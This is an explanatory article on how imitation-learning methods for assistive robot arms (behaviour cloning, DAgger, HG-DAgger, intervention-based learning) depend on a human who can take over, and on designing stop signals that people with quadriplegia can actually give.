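# Robot learning for users who cannot physically take over: where human supervision is assumed and what can replace it

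## Learned robot behaviour, its supervisors, and users who cannot take over

Assistive robot arms do physical tasks for people who cannot use their own arms, such as fetching a cup, wiping a face or bringing food to the mouth. Engineers increasingly train these arms on examples of human behaviour instead of programming each movement, and the usual training and testing methods rely on a person standing by who is able to take over. Some of the people who could benefit most from such an arm cannot take over. Many of them have quadriplegia (also called tetraplegia), the loss of much of the movement and feeling in the arms, trunk and legs, often caused by a spinal cord injury in the neck.

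A single bite of food shows the difficulty. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* describes a feeding robot that Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues developed with two people who have quadriplegia. The arm holds a camera above the plate, and the user selects a piece of food in the picture. A fork skewers the piece, and the arm moves to a waiting position, looks for the user's face and carries the fork to the mouth. During this last movement, a user with a spinal cord injury high in the neck might start to cough, or the fork might come in two centimetres too high.

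An able-bodied diner who wanted to avoid a feeding robot's fork could lean back, push the arm aside, say "stop", press a button, or steer the fork away with a joystick. Someone with a high spinal injury cannot use their hands to push the arm or work a hand-held joystick. Leaning depends on the neck and trunk. In *Feel the Bite*, Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) fed 13 people with severe mobility limitations. Nine could not lean forward to take food from a fork in front of them, so the robot places food inside the mouth. Someone who cannot lean forward probably cannot lean far back either, especially against a headrest.

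Many users can still speak or press a button, but being fed can make it harder to signal the robot. Grice, Lee and colleagues point out in *The Wouse* that feeding can limit speech, and that an arm in front of the face can hide the user's screen or block the camera that lets them move a cursor with their head. They proposed glasses that detect a wince. Nanavati and colleagues' robot has a stop button mounted within the user's reach, which may be beside the head or under the forearm. The user in the example may therefore still be able to signal with a word, a press or a facial movement, but the signal has to work before the fork reaches them.

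An *intervention* is any human act that changes what the robot is doing, including a push, a stop or a moved plate. A *takeover* is an intervention in which a person replaces the robot's commands with their own while it is running. A *run-stop* is a control that halts the robot's motion but does not necessarily meet the formal standard for an emergency stop. A user who cannot take over may still be able to intervene in other ways.

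### How the arm learns what to do

Nanavati and colleagues trace feeding devices back to the 1970s and the Winsford Feeder, whose users pushed food onto a pedal-controlled spoon using a rod worn on the head. Two feeding robots still on sale, Obi and Neater Eater, cost roughly $8,600 and $6,500 and detect neither the food nor the user's face. Wheelchair-mounted arms can do more kinds of tasks, but users typically control them with a joystick, one axis at a time, switching modes to turn the wrist and again to close the gripper.

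That last way of working is *teleoperation*, in which a person, nearby or remote, directly controls the robot's motion. Learning is supposed to relieve the user of this task. The robot learns a *policy*, a rule that turns what it senses into what it does next. For example, a policy may turn camera images into a small arm movement, over and over until the task ends. In *imitation learning*, engineers train the policy on examples of a human, the expert, doing the task. Often the expert teleoperates the robot while a computer records the camera images and the commands that followed.

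In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) built a prototype with a low-cost arm mounted beside a wheelchair tray. Its vision-language-action policies turn a written instruction and camera images into arm movements. Each policy handled one pairing of object and destination and needed only 50 teleoperated demonstrations beyond the model's earlier general training. The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries. Most of the failures were missed grasps, and success varied with changes in lighting and background that a human helper would hardly notice.

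Imitation has a further weakness, called *compounding error*. Experts seldom let the fork stray, so their demonstrations mostly show it on a good path. When the policy makes a small mistake, such as leaving the fork a little low, the camera returns a view that hardly occurs in the examples. The next movement is then likely to be worse and the next view even less familiar, so a slip of a few millimetres can grow over a single reach. An error that would drop a cube on a laboratory table may put a fork against someone's cheek during feeding. The standard remedy is to let the policy act, have the expert supply the right action wherever it strays, and train again with those corrections included. DAgger and HG-DAgger both work this way, and in HG-DAgger the expert takes the controls to make the corrections.

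Not every assistive arm runs on imitation. In Nanavati and colleagues' feeding robot, a policy chooses how to skewer the food, but a conventional motion planner plans the path to the mouth. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026), however, describes a general shift in robotics from teleoperation and pre-set motions to large learned models, and adds that the interface still limits their use for people who are severely paralysed and cannot speak.

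Learned policies also still depend on user input. In a user study of *Assistron* (2026), a system that shares control between a policy and its user, participants directed a robot to rearrange objects and had to give active input 56.5% of the time, 41.7% by joystick and 14.8% by voice. A user without hand function would need another way to give the joystick input. The gaze-controlled arm in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2026) uses neither joystick nor speech. The user looks at a pictogram to choose an object and a task, then watches the robot and corrects it using only their eyes.

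### What quadriplegia leaves a person able to do

The spinal cord sends out eight pairs of nerves in the neck, numbered C1 to C8 from the skull down. Clinicians name an injury after the lowest level that still works normally. Each level from C5 to C8 has a characteristic movement: C5 bends the elbow, C6 lifts the wrist, C7 straightens the elbow and C8 closes the fingers. At the table, a person with a complete C6 injury can usually bring a hand towards the face and may be able to knock it against a large button. Pushing a robot arm away is much harder because it requires straightening the elbow. People with injuries above C5 have little or no useful arm movement.

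An injury may also be complete or incomplete, which WHO's *Spinal cord injury* defines by whether the loss of movement or feeling below the injury is total or partial. It lists weakened breathing muscles among the possible effects. The nerves to the diaphragm leave the cord at C3 to C5, so people with the highest injuries may depend on a ventilator. Most can still talk, because the nerves to the face, tongue and throat come from the brain stem, above the cord. But weak breathing may make the voice quiet, and a person on a ventilator may have to wait for the machine's next breath before calling out.

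A spinal cord injury reduces sensation in roughly the same parts of the body where it reduces movement. The face normally keeps its sensation, so a user will notice a fork on the lip. The same user may not notice a part of the robot pressing on a thigh, or water that is too hot during a wash. Pressure that the user cannot feel can still cause ulcers, which WHO lists as a common complication, along with autonomic dysreflexia, a sudden and dangerous rise in blood pressure that a stimulus below the injury can set off. A supervisor who waits for the user to report pain would miss both.

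Spasms are involuntary muscle contractions that can throw a limb or the head without warning. Jenamani and colleagues describe how a caregiver responds to one during a meal. If the head jerks forward while the spoon is approaching, the caregiver pulls the spoon back. If the spoon is already in the mouth, the caregiver lets it move with the head. The right response therefore changes within a few centimetres of spoon travel, while the user controls neither the head nor the spoon. A spasm may also make the user press a button by accident.

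Locked-in syndrome is near the severe end of the range. It usually follows a stroke in the brain stem and leaves a person awake and aware but unable to speak or to move much besides the eyes. Henry Evans, who co-wrote *The Wouse*, has quadriplegia and cannot speak after a brain-stem stroke, though he can wince at will. A user like him cannot stop a robot if the only way to do so is to say "stop".

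Between these cases, abilities vary so widely that a diagnosis predicts little. Three of the people fed in the study by Jenamani and colleagues had injuries at C4–C5. Only one of them could lean forward for a bite, and one of the other two also had spasms. The man who could lean said he might prefer not to when his neck hurt, so a test on a good day may overstate what a user can do on a bad one. Ability can also differ between a person's two hands. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-day study in which a man with a complete C5 injury drove a mobile robot in his home, using sleeves of electrodes that read the faint muscle signals remaining in his paralysed forearms. His right hand gave less reliable signals than his left, so the researchers assigned it fewer commands.

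This concerns people living with spinal cord injury, of whom WHO estimates there were about 15.4 million in 2021. *Spinal Cord Injury Epidemiology and Causes* (2025), which draws on an international modelling effort called the Global Burden of Disease study, divides the same total into 7.42 million people with neck-level injuries and 7.98 million with injuries below the neck. *Evolving Global Burden of GBD-Defined Spinal Cord Lesions, 2014–2023* (Fani, Gregorczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer edition of the same modelling and reports far more people with spinal cord lesions, 27.54 million in 2023. It also reports 27.31 million for 2014, so the difference between editions must come largely from the model and not from new injuries, which makes WHO's figure safer to quote.

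The National SCI Statistical Center's *Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury Facts and Figures at a Glance* (2024) estimates that 305,000 people in the United States are living with a traumatic spinal cord injury. Among cases since 2015, 47.4% were incomplete tetraplegia and 12.3% were complete tetraplegia. These figures do not measure how many people cannot stop a robot in time, because incomplete tetraplegia can leave a person able to walk or barely able to move a shoulder, and many people who need help with feeding have no cord injury. In the study by Jenamani and colleagues, only five of the 13 people had a cord injury, and the rest had conditions such as multiple sclerosis, spinal muscular atrophy and cerebral palsy. *WAFFLE* (2025), a study of when a robot should offer the next bite, cites a figure of around 3.5 million people in the United States who need help with feeding for any reason.

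### Four roles that laboratories give to one person

The *user* is the person who receives the robot's help. Somebody watches for trouble, somebody can stop the robot, and somebody teaches it by giving demonstrations and corrections. The *supervisor* is whoever is relied on to notice trouble and act on it, so the term covers both watching and stopping.

In a laboratory, one healthy adult or a few colleagues in the same room can do all of this. Lab members ran the tests of *VoiceGuard*, on a fixed tray, and the first author spoke the commands for the routing test. Xiao and Cossovich note that the intended user often cannot physically intervene, and a study with wheelchair users was still under ethics review when they wrote. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes an earlier feeding robot that the first author tested on himself over a long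 period during development. Nine able-bodied people then tried it, followed by eight people with disabilities and finally Henry Evans, at home. That order is sensible for protecting participants, but it also means that the design took shape around people who could move out of the robot's way.

A robot may likewise be taught by people other than its intended users. Jenamani and colleagues used 3,072 recorded contacts to train their robot to tell a spasm from a bite. All the contacts came from six people without mobility limitations, who acted out the spasms. The system later fed its 13 intended users successfully, so training on acted spasms did not prevent it from working, but whether real spasms resemble acted ones would need to be measured.

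Grice and colleagues note that trained observers in clinical and research settings typically remove the immediate need for a stop control that the user can reach. A trial may then finish without injury because an observer was ready to press the stop button, but the published result will make the robot itself look safe.

At home, different people fill these roles. The man in the study by Yang and colleagues drove the robot himself and could switch off his gesture control by voice, but a researcher decided when the software that read his muscles needed retraining, typically twice a day. Users of the feeding robot by Nanavati and colleagues chose their own bites and had their own stop button, but relied on other people to set up the system and cut the food. The roles could be divided less favourably. A user might see the fork coming in wrong but be unable to stop it, while the caregiver who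 could stop it is in the next room and does not see the problem. The engineer who gave the demonstrations might have left, with nobody else there to correct the policy when the robot has to use a new spoon. Anyone who designs such a robot or judges its safety has to work out what happens when the four roles are split between people, and what can replace a role that nobody fills.

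## Finding where a training method depends on human takeover

In several standard training methods, the person who teaches the robot also watches it, decides when it has gone wrong and keeps it from doing damage. The published results depend on one person doing all of this well. This makes it harder to give teaching to somebody else, although it looks like the easiest of the four roles to hand over because an engineer can do it before the robot reaches the user's home. To find out how a method fails without that person, a designer has to look at what data it collects and what someone must be able to do for it to collect the right data.

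### Behaviour cloning

*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. Engineers train a policy to predict the expert's recorded *action* at each step from the *state*, which is what the robot sensed at that moment. The method does not require anyone to watch or correct the robot afterwards, but its guarantee is weak because errors compound.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a number on that weakness. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). Let ε be the probability that the policy π disagrees with the expert π*, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

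J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If a policy disagrees with the expert once in 1,000 steps (ε = 0.001), it may add up to 50² × 0.001 = 2.5 bad steps per run of a 50-step task. The 50 is squared because ε is only an average over the steps. In the worst case, all of the error falls on the first step, where the chance of a slip is then 50 × 0.001, or 5%. After that slip, the robot is in states the expert never showed it and may get all 50 steps wrong, which gives an average of 5% of 50, or 2.5, bad steps per run. If each slip spoiled only its own step, the figure would be 0.05.

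Most tasks will produce fewer mistakes than the worst case, but growth with T² does occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction, in which each output depends on the one before. With the same T and ε, the example's formula gives about 1.2 mistakes per run, roughly 25 times as many as there would be if no mistake led to another.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In one experiment, a policy learned to steer a kart around a floating track in a racing game from recordings of a human player. Adding more laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off. The human's laps were all much the same, and the policy did not learn from them how to recover from its own mistakes.

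### DAgger and the demand for correct labels

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed. It works in rounds:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot runs that policy and records the states it reaches, including the ones it reaches by mistake.
3. For each of those states, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there. This is the *label*.
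4. The engineers add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and at the end keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In step 2, the engineers may also let the expert control the robot for a fraction of the time steps and reduce that fraction each round.

The policy now trains on the states it reaches itself, which changes the bound. If it disagrees with the expert with probability ε on those states, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert acts from then on. With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy that meets this bound to within a small remainder. For T = 50, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.05 bad steps per run, or one every 20 runs, compared with 2.5 per run under behaviour cloning. This comparison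 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because it is harder for a policy to keep ε at 0.001 on its own states, which are messier than the expert's.

Ross and colleagues point out that u stays small when the expert could get back to normal within a few steps of the mistake. When no such recovery exists, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back to T²ε. This matters for robots that touch people, because u is small if a grape rolls off the fork but large if the fork cuts the user's lip, since even a perfect expert could not undo the cut. The bound therefore already depends on an imagined takeover by the expert, although nobody has actually taken over yet.

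On the kart track, each round of DAgger added one lap of data, about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds the policy never fell off.

DAgger requires an expert to label the states that the learner reached with the correct actions, which someone could in principle do from a recording, at their own pace, without moving the robot. In practice, these labels are hard to provide. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that receives 20 commands a second. A 30-second task has 600 states, and the expert must estimate the right movement for each one every time the robot tries the task. (At that length, with ε still at 0.001, the behaviour-cloning bound allows 360 bad steps out of 600, while the DAgger bound with u = 1 allows 0.6, so the labels are worth having.) Each label specifies a small movement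 and rotation in three dimensions, which people find hard to describe without making the movement themselves.

The expert can also be a program. In a second experiment, on a Super Mario game, Ross and colleagues took their labels from a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. A designer with a program that can compute the right movement for a feeding arm could do the same, at least in simulation. Whoever or whatever supplies the labels, a half-trained policy still has to run in step 2. If it runs near someone's face, that person needs protection that DAgger does not provide.

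### HG-DAgger and the human gate

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people give poor labels when they are not in control. A driver normally turns the wheel a little, sees how the car responds and adjusts. Under the simplest version of DAgger, the driver turns a wheel that has no effect on the car, because the policy is steering. Under the mixed version, control switches between driver and policy from one step to the next, so the steering seems to lag. People tend to over-correct when controls lag, and the paper compares the result to the oscillations that pilots can set off while trying to steady an aircraft. The recorded labels then capture the driver's reactions to confusing controls, which the policy should not learn.

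HG-DAgger, for human-gated DAgger, therefore gives the human a gate. The policy drives until the expert sees it entering what they judge to be an unsafe state. The expert takes over, steers back to safety with full and uninterrupted control, and then hands the controls back. At every step the executed action is

g × (human's action) + (1 − g) × (policy's action)

with g equal to 1 while the human has control and 0 otherwise. The training set grows only while g = 1. The method discards everything the policy did on its own and adds only the rescues to the original demonstrations.

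The same process also produces a warning signal. Kelly and colleagues trained an *ensemble*, several neural networks that learn from the same data and act together as one policy. The networks tend to agree where the data are plentiful, but their outputs vary more in unfamiliar states. The *doubt* in a state is the length of the vector of their output variances. If the networks' steering outputs had a variance of 0.3 and their speed outputs had a variance of 0.4, the doubt would be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The computer logged the doubt each time the expert took over, and the average of the last quarter of the log became the threshold between familiar and risky states.

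The HG-DAgger experiments used a driving task in which a car had to weave between stationary cars placed roughly every 30 metres on a two-lane road. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels, then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further behaviour cloning. The threshold also separated safer states from riskier ones. The trained policy had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started from states below the threshold, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 when it started from states above it.

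On a real car with simulated obstacles, the behaviour-cloning policy collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that the vehicle data are too limited for firm statistical conclusions.

The expert in the car took over by turning the steering wheel and handed back control by pressing a button, while a second person, a safety driver, watched throughout. In a footnote, Kelly and colleagues exclude applications where the expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations". A person with a high spinal injury who is being fed by a robot is often in that position, because they may identify the danger but be unable to react in time.

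A slow supervisor can miss rescues and also raise the safety threshold the method learns. If the user notices the fork going wrong but needs two more seconds to send a signal, the log records the doubt two seconds late. By then the robot is probably in a less familiar situation and the doubt is higher, which raises the learned threshold. Kelly and colleagues found that raising the threshold by even a fairly small factor caused dangerous places on their map of the road to be marked as safe. Nobody appears to have measured this effect with slow supervisors, but it follows from how the method computes the threshold.

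### When the robot reads silence as approval

HG-DAgger throws away the time during which the expert does nothing. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, saw useful information there. If an attentive expert leaves the robot alone, its behaviour is presumably good enough. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, gives every pair of state and action a cost score and sorts each run into parts:

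- Steps that the expert let pass count as good enough, and their score should fall below a fixed line.
- The steps just before a takeover count as bad, and their score should lie above the line. In the experiments this covered the last 15 steps, or about three metres of driving.
- During a takeover, the expert's action should score better than any alternative in the same state.

Spencer and colleagues compared three training methods on a one-tenth-scale car that had to turn right without hitting anything. Behaviour cloning still failed after 1,680 expert samples. HG-DAgger needed 223 samples of human control and Expert Intervention Learning needed 311, but the HG-DAgger car weaved jerkily because it had learned mostly from abrupt rescues. The Expert Intervention Learning car drove more smoothly because it also learned from approval of the smooth stretches.

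The method by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues explicitly assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves the good-enough region. Peer reviewers doubted this assumption. One wrote that it would probably fail with real people, who are inconsistent and cannot stay constantly attentive. Another asked how learning would be affected if some of the data were mislabeled. These reviewers had able-bodied drivers in mind. When a user sees the error but cannot act on it, the wrong labels come from physical inability rather than inattention, so better instructions could not fix them.

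A small calculation shows the size of the problem. Assume a run of 1,000 steps, 50 of them bad, and a supervisor whose every intervention removes one bad step from the pile marked "good enough". A supervisor who catches 45 leaves 955 steps in the pile, five of them bad, or 0.5%. One who catches only 10 leaves 990 steps with 40 bad ones, or 4%. Someone who can catch none leaves 5%, which is the rate before anybody looked. In general, if a share p of the steps is bad and the supervisor catches a share c of those, the bad share of the silent steps is

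p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

As c falls towards zero, silence tells the robot nothing at all, while the algorithm goes on treating it as praise.

The calculation also assumes that the supervisor misses bad steps at random, but a user will miss more of them when the fork is at the mouth, because signalling is hardest then. The mistakes that pass as approved would therefore cluster in the most dangerous part of the task. A spasm could also press the button during a good approach, and a method that marks the preceding 15 steps as bad would then teach the robot to avoid them.

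Spencer and colleagues also simulated supervisors who intervened more or less readily. A supervisor who constantly stepped in slowed learning and used more expert samples. The robot failed to learn with a supervisor who almost never intervened, because it received neither corrections nor demonstrations.

More encouragingly, they prove that the good-or-bad signal is enough to learn a near-optimal policy in this sense without demonstrated movements, for example from emergency stops alone. A user who can work a single switch could supply this signal. It must still arrive on time, though, and Spencer and colleagues note that learning from only half of the available feedback is slower.

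*Intervention Weighted Regression* is more cautious in how it uses the periods when the human doesn't take over. Mandlekar and colleagues observed that robot arm tasks often have *bottlenecks*, short stretches where only a precise sequence of movements works, such as pushing a coffee pod into its slot. People tend to take over just before a bottleneck and let go after it, so the timing of a takeover shows where the task is difficult. The method keeps both the human's steps and the policy's own, and samples equally from each during training. The policy learns to handle the bottleneck from the human's steps, while training on its own steps keeps the new version from drifting far from the old one and making new mistakes. In simulated threading and coffee-making tasks, this worked better than training on the same number of samples from full demonstrations.

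When the operator's steps and the policy's own steps get equal shares of the training weight, each operator step counts for more the rarer interventions are. If the operator steers for 50 steps of a 1,000-step run, each of those steps weighs as much as 19 of the policy's own. If the operator manages only 10, each weighs as much as 99. A single muddled command from someone struggling with the controls would then have a large influence on training.

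Training on steps that nobody corrected can make a policy much worse, even when a capable person is supervising. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from two simulated tasks, with 100 corrected runs collected for each. In the first, a robot arm had to put strawberries in a bowl, and it succeeded in 53.2% of attempts before any correction. Training on the original demonstrations plus the corrections, as HG-DAgger does, raised this to 92.8%. Training on everything, including the policy's own uncorrected steps, lowered it to 10.8%. In the second task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the two approaches reached 90.0% and 88.0% respectively. The tasks used different robots and different kinds of policy, so comparing them cannot explain why training on everything did so much worse only in the first. Unlike the scheme of Spencer and colleagues, training on everything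 also copied the half-second before each takeover.

A designer who wants to keep learning from silence could log whether the user was able to signal at each step. Silence might count as weak approval when the user was free to speak or reach the switch, but it should count as missing data when the user couldn't signal, for example because they had a fork in their mouth.

### What the operators of 2026 hold in their hands

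Newer work has done far more to improve human takeover than to replace it. I3L is a good example because it reports some of the strongest results and describes its equipment in detail. The operator of its two-armed mobile robot holds a pair of *leader arms*, small motorised copies of the robot's arms, each with seven joints. While the policy runs, the leader arms move along with the robot's arms, so they are already in the right pose if the operator needs them. Copper tape on the grips detects the operator's hand, and touching either grip gives the operator control of the whole robot. Game controllers attached to the leader arms steer the wheeled base, the torso and the grippers.

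Ai and colleagues ran four rounds of correction on eight tasks, from hanging a mug to preparing breakfast. Operators used the leader equipment on the six real-world tasks, with a single-arm version for two of them. On the two simulated tasks, an operator used a keyboard to start and end corrections that a program carried out. Average success without help rose from 25.6% to 93.9%. Using the same number of runs for ordinary demonstrations produced less than half the improvement. The time under correction in each run fell by 72% between the first round and the fourth. Operators still had to supervise every run, and Ai and colleagues did not count the time spent watching.

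Two engineering details of the mobile robot raise concerns for a user in a wheelchair. When the operator takes over, the commands blend from the policy's to the human's over two seconds. This is sensible for a heavy machine holding a bowl but slow for a fork near an eye. When the operator lets go, control returns to the policy after about a third of a second. The software also treats a disconnected touch sensor as a release, so the robot resumes whenever it loses contact with the operator. This assumes that someone who has let go is satisfied, but the robot would respond the same way to a user whose hand has slipped off.

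*Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, a pair of robot arms with many-jointed humanlike hands. Operators press foot pedals to intervene and wear a motion-capture glove on each hand, with a virtual-reality controller mounted on the back to track the wrist. The main difficulty was a *gesture jump*. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, a direct switch makes the robot open its hand and drop the drill. Li and colleagues had the robot follow only the changes in the operator's hand after takeover. In a test with a bread clip, this cut the sudden jump in the hand command by 99.8%.

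The study also compared full takeover with a "copilot" mode, in which the policy keeps running and the human adds small adjustments. An hour of copilot corrections generally improved the policy more than an hour of full takeovers. This matters for users with little movement because it suggests that good teaching data need not come from complete control of the robot. However, the two operators in the study had full use of their fingers, wrists and feet.

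These are only two systems, but their competitors appear to make similar physical demands. Ai and colleagues list three earlier interfaces that can correct a running policy, and all three require the operator to guide a leader device or a handle by hand. In 2020, Mandlekar and colleagues used cheaper equipment. Their remote operators watched the robot in a web browser and moved its arm by holding down a button on a smartphone while moving the phone through the air. Someone who cannot grip or lift a phone could use neither this equipment nor the leader arms.

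### A checklist for any training method

An assessor can find where a training method depends on human takeover by checking which of five things it requires a person to do: *perceive* the trouble, *judge* that it calls for action, *act in time*, *produce the right motion*, and *hand back control* when the trouble is over. These requirements differ between methods.

| Method | Perceive | Judge | Act in time | Produce the right motion | Hand back control |
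|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | No | No | Yes, in the demonstrations | No |
| DAgger with labels from recordings | Yes, afterwards | Yes, afterwards | No | Yes, as a label for every step | No |
| HG-DAgger and the 2026 takeover systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
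| Expert Intervention Learning from stops alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, but someone must restart the robot |

The table covers only what each method needs for learning. Under all of them, including the first two, someone must also be able to stop a half-trained robot when it is near a person.

Whether a user can meet a demand depends more on the person than on the diagnosis. The next table is a starting point for three kinds of user, for use only until the individual can be tested with the real robot and switch.

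| Demand | Complete C6 injury, clear voice | Injury above C5, on a ventilator | Locked-in syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Mostly; fails for pressure or heat below the injury | Mostly; fails for pressure or heat below the injury | Fails when the arm blocks the view |
| Judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Act in time | Often, by voice or a large button; may fail with food in the mouth | May fail while waiting for the next breath | May fail if the arm hides the eyes or face from the sensor |
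| Produce the right motion | Fails with grips, gloves and most joysticks | Fails with any hand control | Fails with any hand control |
| Hand back control | Yes, by voice or button; fails if it means letting go of a grip | Yes, by voice; fails if it means letting go of a grip | Possible with a deliberate eye signal |

The assumption that the user has good judgement holds in all three columns. The user usually knows better than anyone whether a bite is coming at a bad moment, but the standard methods can use that knowledge only if the user expresses it through skilled movement. Perception needs more care than it usually gets. Kelly and colleagues assume that the human has more information than the policy, which is reasonable for a driver. But a user who cannot feel the robot's elbow pressing on their thigh may have less information about that contact than a force sensor in the arm provides.

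### Leaving the training to able-bodied experts

Nothing in the mathematics requires the user to be the one who teaches the robot. Able-bodied experts can demonstrate and correct in a laboratory until the policy works, and the user then receives the finished policy. In HG-DAgger, for example, the human intervenes only during training, and the final policy acts alone. This is a good solution for training in the narrow sense, and designers should use it.

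Even a very good policy sometimes fails once the robot is in use. If a feeding policy matched the 93.9% average of I3L on every bite, a meal of 30 bites would include about two failures, and none of the I3L tasks involved touching a person. An expert was there to deal with such failures during training, but at the table somebody or something else has to notice them and respond. This is why some methods have the robot detect trouble and call for help.

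At home, the robot will also reach states that it did not reach in the laboratory. DAgger's bound covers the states that the policy reached during training, with the people, chairs and spoons present then. A user who sits lower, or whose head moves in a spasm, takes the robot outside those states. Another round of corrections would fix this, but the person best placed to give them at home is the user, who would need a way to do so with very little effort.

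A less visible problem is that the expert's own abilities shape what the robot learns to treat as acceptable. An expert who can pull the arm back in half a second can let the fork drift closer to the cheek before stepping in. Spencer and colleagues recommend that experts wait when they can, because fewer interventions mean less work. The robot then learns to treat every near miss the expert tolerates as good enough, even though the user could not have stopped the arm from there. A designer can counter this by measuring how long the slowest intended user takes to get a stop signal through, and instructing the training experts to intervene at least that much earlier. Simulations by Spencer and colleagues suggest that this stricter supervision would require more expert samples.

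## Choosing a stop signal the user can give

How long a user takes to stop the robot depends first on which movement sends the signal. Grice and colleagues note that robot stop buttons are usually large, obvious and easy to press. However, a user still needs an arm that can reach them. In the home study by Yang and colleagues, the robot carried its run-stop button on its head, where a researcher or caregiver could press it. A driving error brought the robot's arm and wrist against the user's torso. He was not injured, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the motors' built-in current limits are conservative enough. These limits stop a joint when it meets too much resistance, so they act only after contact and give the user no way to prevent it.

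A designer can look for a better signal by elimination:

1. List every movement that the user controls reliably.
2. Cross out the movements that the task or the robot blocks, and those that the task itself makes the user perform.
3. Cross out the movements that the user already needs for commanding the robot.
4. Test what remains with the user, during the real task.

### Listing the movements

MASTER, a French robot arm at a fixed workstation, is an early example of fitting the stop to the user. *Man machine cooperation in the robotized system MASTER* (Détriché, Lesigne and colleagues, 1990) describes its intended users as severely disabled people who could safely stay alone for a few hours a day. With no attendant present, they had to be able to press the stop button themselves. According to Grice and colleagues, an occupational therapist placed the button wherever the user still had useful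 movement, such as at the foot, chin, elbow or shoulder.

*Clinical evaluation of the 'MASTER' robot system* (1993) describes a year of trials of the first prototype in French rehabilitation centres. The developers then made many changes in response to criticism from staff and users. Staff were presumably within call throughout, so the trials could not show whether the stop would be enough for someone alone at home.

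The first list of candidate signals should be long, because the best one may not be obvious. Yang and colleagues screened 23 hand and wrist gestures, including rest, to find five that their user could drive the robot with. A list for a stop signal should also cover the chin, cheeks, shoulders, feet, breath, voice, eyes and brows. Feet are worth testing even in someone with a neck injury, because an incomplete injury can spare some movement there.

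The list also goes out of date. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that feeds people, gives them drinks and wipes their mouths. The project began with interviews with 21 people who need help with eating. Some said the way they would want to control the robot changes with their energy over the day and with their illness over the years. A stop signal chosen in the morning should therefore also pass a test in the evening, and the tests should be repeated as the illness progresses.

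Spasms can rule out a movement that otherwise looks ideal. If a user's head sometimes jerks to the left, a switch beside the left cheek will register every jerk as a stop. The right cheek may be a better place for the switch, even if the user finds it slightly harder to press there.

### Crossing out what the task blocks or imitates

Robohub's *robotic assistive devices for independent living* describes a study in which participants preferred speech overall. All of them also saw a use for a brain-signal headset when speech fails, such as while brushing their teeth or when they have trouble breathing. Speaking is also difficult while being fed, and the robot's arm can block a screen or an eye tracker.

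One of the two people who used FEAST at home, a user with a C4–C6 injury, had set up "keep head still" as a gesture for mouth wiping. With the wiper at their mouth, they could not see the screen that showed what the robot was waiting for, and they suggested adding a small display to the gripper. A user who stops the robot with a gesture would also need some sign that the gesture has registered, such as a beep.

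Ordinary movements during the task can also trigger the signal. FEAST's other home user, who has multiple sclerosis, leaned forward and down to sip from a straw. The robot detected this as a nod, which meant "finished", and took the drink away too soon. She switched to a button for drinking. The user with the C4–C6 injury expected that talking to a companion would set off the open-mouth gesture for requesting a bite, so they replaced it with holding the mouth open continuously.

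These errors in commands only made users miss a sip or briefly annoyed them. If a stop signal overlapped with ordinary movements in the same way, the robot would halt every time the user drank or laughed. Watching the user eat a whole meal with a caregiver, before introducing a robot, would show which movements the user already makes while eating.

### Keeping the stop apart from the commands

Grice and colleagues describe another early robot workstation, built around a powered prosthetic arm, whose user could stop any motion with a single press of a chin switch. The switch was also the main way to command the arm, so it was always in place and the user got plenty of practice with it. But if it broke or slipped out of position, the user could neither command the arm nor stop it. A press meant to stop the arm could also start the next motion if the current one had just finished. The arm's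 designers made such mistakes less dangerous by limiting its speed and force and keeping most of its working area away from the user.

DeVAR, an American workstation robot, did not rely on one channel. VanderLoos (1999) describes a small arm hanging from an overhead track above a desk, with voice recognition that handled one word at a time and worked for one particular user's voice. People with high-level quadriplegia tested it in clinical and vocational settings, according to *Use of a Rehabilitation Robot in a Classroom Setting*. Saying "stop" halted the arm, but Grice and colleagues list three further ways in which it could stop:

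- The user could press a "panic switch" near the cheek.
- A loud noise stopped the arm, so a shout could work even if the software did not recognise it as a word.
- The arm stopped when it met an obstruction of more than about 2 kg.

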